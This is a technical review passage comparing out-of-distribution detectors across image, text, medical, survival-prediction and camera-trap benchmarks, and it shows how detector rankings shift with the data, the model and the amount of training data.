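*No True State-of-the-Art?* tested how stable the detector ranking is across the standard photo datasets. It compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN as ID. It used the same classifier design throughout and no OOD images for tuning. It then repeated the comparison with classifiers trained on 10% of the ID images. The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

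| Comparison | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN better than MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis better than MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis better than ODIN | 12 | 3 |

With all the training images, no detector always won, but the ranking was fairly stable. With a tenth of them, the Mahalanobis score went from usually beating ODIN to usually losing to it. The researchers blame the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. This network's last hidden layer usually has 512 features, which give the matrix about 131,000 distinct entries, and 10% of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. The ranking still depended on the amount of training data when the researchers tuned both detectors on OOD images, with the Mahalanobis score winning on 11 pairs with all the training images and on six with a tenth of them.

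Two artificial examples in the paper show why neither kind of score is always better. In one, the OOD points lie far from the training points but also far from the boundary between the two classes. The classifier's confidence is very high there, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point reaches 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray training points. MSP has an AUROC of 100% there, and the distance score has 32.5%.

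### Seventeen kinds of in-distribution data

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, the audit that found an ImageNet photograph duplicated in Places, also tested seven detectors on 17 ID datasets to see what happens when the ID data change. It used CLIP, which can classify images using only a list of class names, so changing the ID dataset didn't require training a new network. The table gives FPR95 for six of the datasets, and its last two rows cover all the datasets except one, which overlapped with its own OOD set. MSP and MCM both apply softmax to the similarities between an image and the class names, but MCM uses a higher temperature. GL-MCM also compares parts of the image with the names.

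| ID data | MSP | MCM | GL-MCM | Maximum logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68% | 61% | 51% | 75% | 97% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77% | 23% | 47% | 2% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 98% | 88% | 61% | 22% | 0% | 38% |
| Paintings | 89% | 90% | 83% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 83% | 68% | 65% | 78% | 39% | 89% |
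| MNIST | 35% | 32% | 32% | 24% | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Average | 63.7% | 55.8% | 52.4% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| Worst | 98% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

Every detector misses more than 80% of the OOD images for at least one ID dataset. The Mahalanobis score has the best average, but anyone choosing by the ImageNet result would have ruled it out and picked NegLabel. NegLabel has the second-best average and the best worst case, but it is the worst of the seven detectors on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

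The researchers explain the reversals by two quantities. Let $\ell_c$ be the similarity between an image and the name of class c. The level, $\max_c \ell_c$, measures how well the image matches its best class. The sharpness, $\max_c \ell_c-\operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c$, measures how far that class stands out from the rest. The maximum logit is the level itself. MCM depends only on differences between similarities, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. At a high temperature T, with K classes, it is approximately

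$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}}(x)\approx\frac1K+\frac{1}{KT}\left(\max_c \ell_c-\operatorname{mean}_c \ell_c\right)$$

Suppose one image has a similarity of 0.30 to its best class and 0.20 to every other class, and a second image has 0.20 and 0.10. MCM gives both the same score, but the maximum logit rates the first as more familiar.

On CUB-200, the maximum logit, which measures the level of the match, misses 2% of the OOD images, while MCM, which measures its sharpness, misses 23%. This is probably because any photograph of a bird matches all 200 bird names fairly well, so no single name stands out much, while other photographs match none of them. On ImageNet, a familiar image usually matches one of the thousand names much better than the rest, and an unfamiliar one doesn't, so sharpness is more informative. MCM misses 61% of the OOD images there and the maximum logit 75%. Part of the reversal comes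 from the number of names. Adding ImageNet classes while keeping the same OOD images put the maximum logit further behind MCM.

NegLabel depends instead on its list of extra words. The method is supposed to choose words that suit the ID classes, but the words it picked for CIFAR-100 and MNIST overlapped by around 90% with those it picked for ImageNet.

The audit overstates some failures because the researchers reused the same pool of OOD photographs for many of the ID datasets and didn't remove images that show ID classes. The paintings, for example, cover hundreds of everyday objects, so a detector may accept a photograph because it shows one of them. But even without the five sets of drawings, paintings and other renderings, every detector except the maximum logit misses more than 80% of the OOD images for at least one ID dataset.

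The best detector can also depend on the model. The researchers compared five of the detectors on CLIP and two similar models, using 13 groups of ID data. In seven groups, the best detector was not the same for all three models. They propose converting a detector's score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles among ID images and using the lowest of the three, so that an image has to look normal on all three measures. On five standard tasks, this reduced the gap in average FPR95 between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3, but they had developed the rule on those same tasks. When they applied it unchanged to the other two models, MCM improved on average but got worse on five of the ten combinations of model and task.

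### Faces, book reviews and X-rays

Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, built tests in which one property of the data changes gradually while the classes stay the same:

- **Age:** A network learns to tell men from women in photographs of 26-year-olds, then sees younger and younger people, down to the age of one.
- **Year:** A network learns to tell positive from negative Amazon book reviews written in 2005, then sees reviews from each year up to 2014.
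- **Brightness:** A network learns to predict a child's sex from an X-ray of the hand, then sees darker and brighter copies.

The year and the age are natural shifts. The researchers changed the brightness themselves, to imitate differences between X-ray machines.

MSP and ODIN detected the change in age but the Mahalanobis score didn't. With the book reviews it was the other way round, and MSP and ODIN had AUROCs below 50%. All three detected the change in brightness. To explain this, Park and colleagues looked at where the shifted examples lay among the network's features:

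| Shifted examples | Position | MSP and ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger faces | Between the two classes, close to the training data | Detect them | Misses them |
| Later reviews | Far from the boundary and from the training data | Miss them | Detects them |
| Darker or brighter X-rays | Near the boundary, far from the training data | Detect them | Detects them |

The first two rows match the artificial examples in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, so those were not mere curiosities.

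The reviews also separate topic from style better than Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 text tests did. When they tested a film-review classifier on product reviews, the subject and the source changed together. In these reviews, the product category and the labels stay the same, while later reviews are shorter and use more adjectives. The separation isn't perfect, because people in 2014 were also reviewing different books.

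MSP may not have been wrong to accept the later reviews. The classifier was more confident on reviews from later years, and a short review full of adjectives may be easier to classify. If the classifier's answers stayed correct, flagging those reviews would not prevent any errors. The Mahalanobis score would still be the better choice for detecting changes in the writing.

### Tissue samples, surgery and brain scans

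In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks, using 14 datasets. One network identifies dividing cells in tissue images, and its near-OOD images come from other kinds of tumour, some in dogs. A second recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and its near-OOD images show different instruments, mostly in the same kind of operation. A third separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease, and its near-OOD scans show strokes or large tumours, or come from a different type of scanner.

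The table compares the near-OOD AUROCs with those on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures are averages of Long and colleagues' results on SSB-Hard and NINCO, except for the ViM figure, which comes from Gutbrod and colleagues.

| Detector | ImageNet | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 81.2% | 55.7% | 39.0% | 84.3% |
| MSP | 76.2% | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% |
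| Nearest neighbours | 71.9% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% |

The two detectors that do worst on ImageNet do best on all three medical tasks. Across the 24 detectors, those that use the network's features tended to do better on medical images, and those that use its logits or probabilities did better on ImageNet. A possible explanation, which Gutbrod and colleagues suggest but haven't tested, is that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so the training images may form tighter clusters. In the tissue and surgery datasets, the standard deviation of the pixel values is about 0.15, compared with 0.23 for ImageNet.

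In the surgery task, the network's confidence could be badly misleading. When it labelled images "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79% for images from the ID videos, but 94% for images of robotic instruments in operations on pigs.

Natural shifts aren't always harder to detect than standard ones. ViM and nearest neighbours were nearly perfect on the brain scans, and both reached 100% when the unfamiliar scans showed hearts or abdomens.

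The multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis score has the highest average in the comparison, 96.1%, but its weights were learned from held-out parts of the same OOD datasets, which inflates results. The score also seems to respond largely to the equipment. Its AUROC was 99.2% on tissue images that differed from the training images mainly in the scanner, compared with 91.8% on other tumours. It performed poorly on a new tumour type from the same scanner and hospital, but was nearly perfect when the species, scanner and hospital all changed. Gutbrod and colleagues consider it useful to detect a new scanner, because medical training sets are often too small for a classifier to cope with one, but the 96.1% average would mislead a hospital that wants to find unknown diseases.

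Some evidence suggests that rankings carry over better within medicine. *MaRS* (2026) introduces a detector that reconstructs an image's features and applies the Mahalanobis distance to the errors. It consistently outperformed the existing detectors across three types of medical image and several kinds of shift, although these results come from the method's designers, who chose the tests. ViM also beat MSP on all three of Gutbrod and colleagues' tasks, so a ranking from one medical benchmark may be a better guide to another than a ranking from ImageNet is.

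### Scanner settings and survival predictions

In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used CT scans of 2,366 people with head and neck cancer, taken for treatment planning between 2005 and 2017. They split the scans by four recorded settings: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. For example, they treated scans with 2 mm slices as ID and those with 2.5 mm slices as OOD. For each setting, they trained networks to predict four outcomes, such as how long a patient would live or remain free of cancer at its original site.

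Standard detectors performed near or below chance. Averaged over the four settings, AUROC was 50–55% for MSP, depending on the outcome, and 41–45% for energy. Energy scores an input as more familiar when its logits are larger. In these networks, the logits describe risk over time and tend to be strongly negative for familiar scans. They were closer to zero for unfamiliar scans, so energy scored those as more familiar.

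Zhao and colleagues offer a simple alternative, HazardDev, based on the hazard $h_i$. This is the predicted chance that the event happens in time interval i if it hasn't happened before:

$$\mathrm{HazardDev}(x)=\sum_i\left(h_i(x)-\bar h_i\right)$$

Here $\bar h_i$ is the average hazard over the training patients. HazardDev did better than the standard detectors, with average AUROCs of 56–59%. But because the averages $\bar h_i$ are the same for every patient, the score ranks patients by their total predicted hazard. A seriously ill patient scanned with familiar settings would therefore look more out-of-distribution than a healthier patient scanned with unfamiliar ones.

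The benchmark also measures how much each change of setting harms the predictions. It uses the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. For overall survival, a longer exposure time lowered the C-index only from 0.73 to 0.69, and HazardDev detected those scans with an AUROC of 62%. For the cancer's return at its original site, a higher tube current lowered the C-index more, from 0.74 to 0.60, but HazardDev's AUROC was only 55%. Across all 16 combinations of setting and outcome, the correlation between its AUROC and the harm was 0.26, so such a detector would be of little help in avoiding bad predictions.

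Zhao and colleagues also repeated the overall-survival test with a different type of network. The six detectors with the highest average AUROCs kept the same order. The paper reports that the ranking changed, which is true for individual settings.

### Scoring the drop from a standard test

Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried to measure directly how well standard results carry over. In their tests, one class is ID and all the others are OOD. They add altered copies of the ID test images, which a detector should still accept, and define a Generalizability Score:

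$$\mathrm{GS}=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{with altered copies}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{standard}}$$

The table shows results for copies that were rotated, flipped, cropped or recoloured. A result of zero means the alterations made no difference, and a negative result means the detector did worse. The detector scores each image by its distance to the nearest training image in the feature space of a pretrained network.

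| Pretrained network | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, with altered copies | GS on CIFAR-10 | GS on 30 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 83.6% | −6.6 | −4.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.5% | 68.4% | −21.1 | −12.3 |
| Vision transformer, base | 94.9% | 80.2% | −14.7 | −3.5 |
| Vision transformer, large | 99.3% | 93.9% | −5.4 | −0.1 |

The large transformer ranks first with or without altered copies, but the order of the other models changes. The base transformer beats ResNet-50 by almost five points on the standard CIFAR-10 test but trails it by more than three with altered copies. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the large transformer loses almost nothing.

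CSI had the largest drop among complete detection methods. With aeroplanes as the ID class, its AUROC fell from 89.8% to 52.1% when Khazaie and colleagues included copies rotated by 90 degrees. This is unsurprising, because CSI learns to distinguish images from rotated copies of themselves. The drop matters more for factory images, where screws may appear at any angle, than for street photographs, which are rarely sideways.

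The Generalizability Score can be misleading on its own, because a detector that guesses on both tests gets a perfect zero. The score can also get worse when a detector improves. Rescaling the features of ResNet-50 to a fixed length raised its AUROC on the set with noise, blur and similar distortions from 82.5% to 84.1%, but its Generalizability Score fell from −7.7 to −10.9 because its result on the standard test rose more. The alterations are also artificial, so despite the paper's title, these tests are weak evidence of how a detector would perform at a new hospital or with a new camera.

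### Camera traps and the cost of field data

Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, provide real rather than simulated shifts. A classifier can learn the background at each camera and then fail at a new site. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests based on real shifts, includes a camera-trap dataset with 182 categories, whose test pictures come from cameras not used in training. It tests whether the classifier still names the animal correctly, not whether a detector flags the picture as out-of-distribution. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) changes both the region and some of the species, which is realistic but makes it hard to tell which change caused an error.

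*SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time pictures from Japanese farmland and woods, is closer to what a comparison of detectors needs. It varies region, camera placement, image type and lighting within one dataset, and measures AUROC and FPR95 for unseen species. Such tests are needed in practice because, as *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes, several well-known wildlife classifiers have no way to flag an animal outside their list. One of them, SpeciesNet, was trained on more than 60 million images, so it is also difficult to find animals that it has never seen.

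Field data take a lot of work to prepare. For *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of British wildlife, a program drew 20,988 boxes around animals. People then removed 774, adjusted 225 and added 180 for animals the program had missed. Some of the supposedly separate test images were also in the training archive, so the study also reports results for a smaller set, from contributors with no images in that archive. This set has 1,850 images and no muntjac or red squirrels. In *WILDS*, about 35% of the camera-trap pictures contain no animal, and some of the labels are wrong.

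A benchmark can have many images but few independent cases. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which tested wildlife classifiers at African sites, calculated its margins of error by resampling whole camera sites where it could, because pictures from one camera resemble each other. The medical benchmarks look small by this standard. In *OpenMIBOOD*, the ID test images for the surgery task are 427 frames from one operation, and those for the tissue task come from five slides. In *CURE-OOD*, each test has 100 ID and 100 OOD scans, so an AUROC near 50% has a margin of error of about ±8 points.

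Taking all the clear test frames from a single operation may also have distorted a result. Energy had an AUROC of only 23.7% for frames with moderate smoke, meaning that it usually scored them as more familiar than clear ones. The smoky frames came from five operations, four of which had also supplied training images, while the operation that supplied the clear test frames was not used in training. The smoky frames may have scored as more familiar because most of them shared patients and lighting with the training images.

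It is also often unclear what should count as OOD. Gutbrod and colleagues treat tumours from dogs as a semantic shift, although the correct label for a dividing cell is the same in dogs. They class CT scans as near-OOD because they expect a network trained on MRI scans to be unreliable on them, even though the scans are of the same people with the same diagnoses. Both choices are defensible, but another team could make different ones and get a different detector ranking.

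Replication is also harder than with CIFAR-10. Privacy rules restrict much medical data, and Gutbrod and colleagues needed permission to use the surgical videos before the organisers published their own results. Gutbrod's team does provide scripts that rebuild its test sets from the original files.

### Models without a fixed list of classes

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that nobody can make a test set of unseen classes for large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, because these models are trained on huge, often secret collections of images and text. They instead count an object as OOD if it has little to do with the rest of the scene or appears in an unusual form. They searched everyday and street photographs for such objects, using two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to select those whose names matched the image poorly. The harder part of the benchmark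 contains objects that both models selected.

The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items asking whether an image contains a certain object. Most of the ten models tested were 20 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the harder items than on ordinary ones, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, dropped 26 points. The gap is partly by design, since an object that two models fail to match is likely to be difficult for others. The test also measures how often models answer wrongly, not whether a detector flags unfamiliar input.

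Several of the models failed mainly by missing objects. Detectors that give one score to a whole image may not help with such errors, because a street scene can look ordinary even when the model has missed a pedestrian.
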